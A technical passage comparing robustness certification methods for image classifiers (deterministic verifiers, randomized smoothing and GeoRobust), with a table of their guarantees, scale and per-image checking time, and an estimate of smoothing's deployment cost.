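Supporters of deterministic methods reject smoothing too. Yang and colleagues call its analyses "inherently unsound" because these may declare a range robust when it contains an error. Cohen and colleagues, who have aircraft in mind, rule out both smoothing and "unsound methods" because they lack the deterministic guarantees needed. Batten and colleagues say more mildly that smoothing gives only probabilistic certificates. Conversely, *GSmooth* calls the performance of deterministic methods on realistic datasets unsatisfactory.

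Smoothing and GeoRobust are unsound in different senses. Smoothing has a stated probability of error, while GeoRobust gives no probability that its estimate is wrong. Lowering smoothing's probability of error shortens the certified distance only slightly. If all 10,000 noisy copies agree, going from one in a thousand to one in a million shortens it from about 3.2σ to 3.0σ.

| | Pixel constraints and a verifier | Randomized smoothing | GeoRobust |
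|---|---|---|---|
| A positive result means | Right label at every parameter value | The same, with a small stated chance of error | No failure found, and an estimate that none exists |
| Classifier covered | The original network | The vote | The original network |
| Network runs per prediction in use | 1 | Up to 10,000 | 1 |
| Large example | 17-layer network on Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Transformer with 300 million parameters on ImageNet |
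| Time to check one image | 3.7 s | 200 to 2,000 s | About 10 s |

Smoothing may require too much computation in deployment, even where a small chance of error is acceptable. The guarantee covers the vote, so the deployed system has to run the vote on every image. In the ImageNet experiment of Fischer and colleagues, two GPUs performed about 1,260 network runs per second. At that speed, a vote with 10,000 copies of an image takes about eight seconds.
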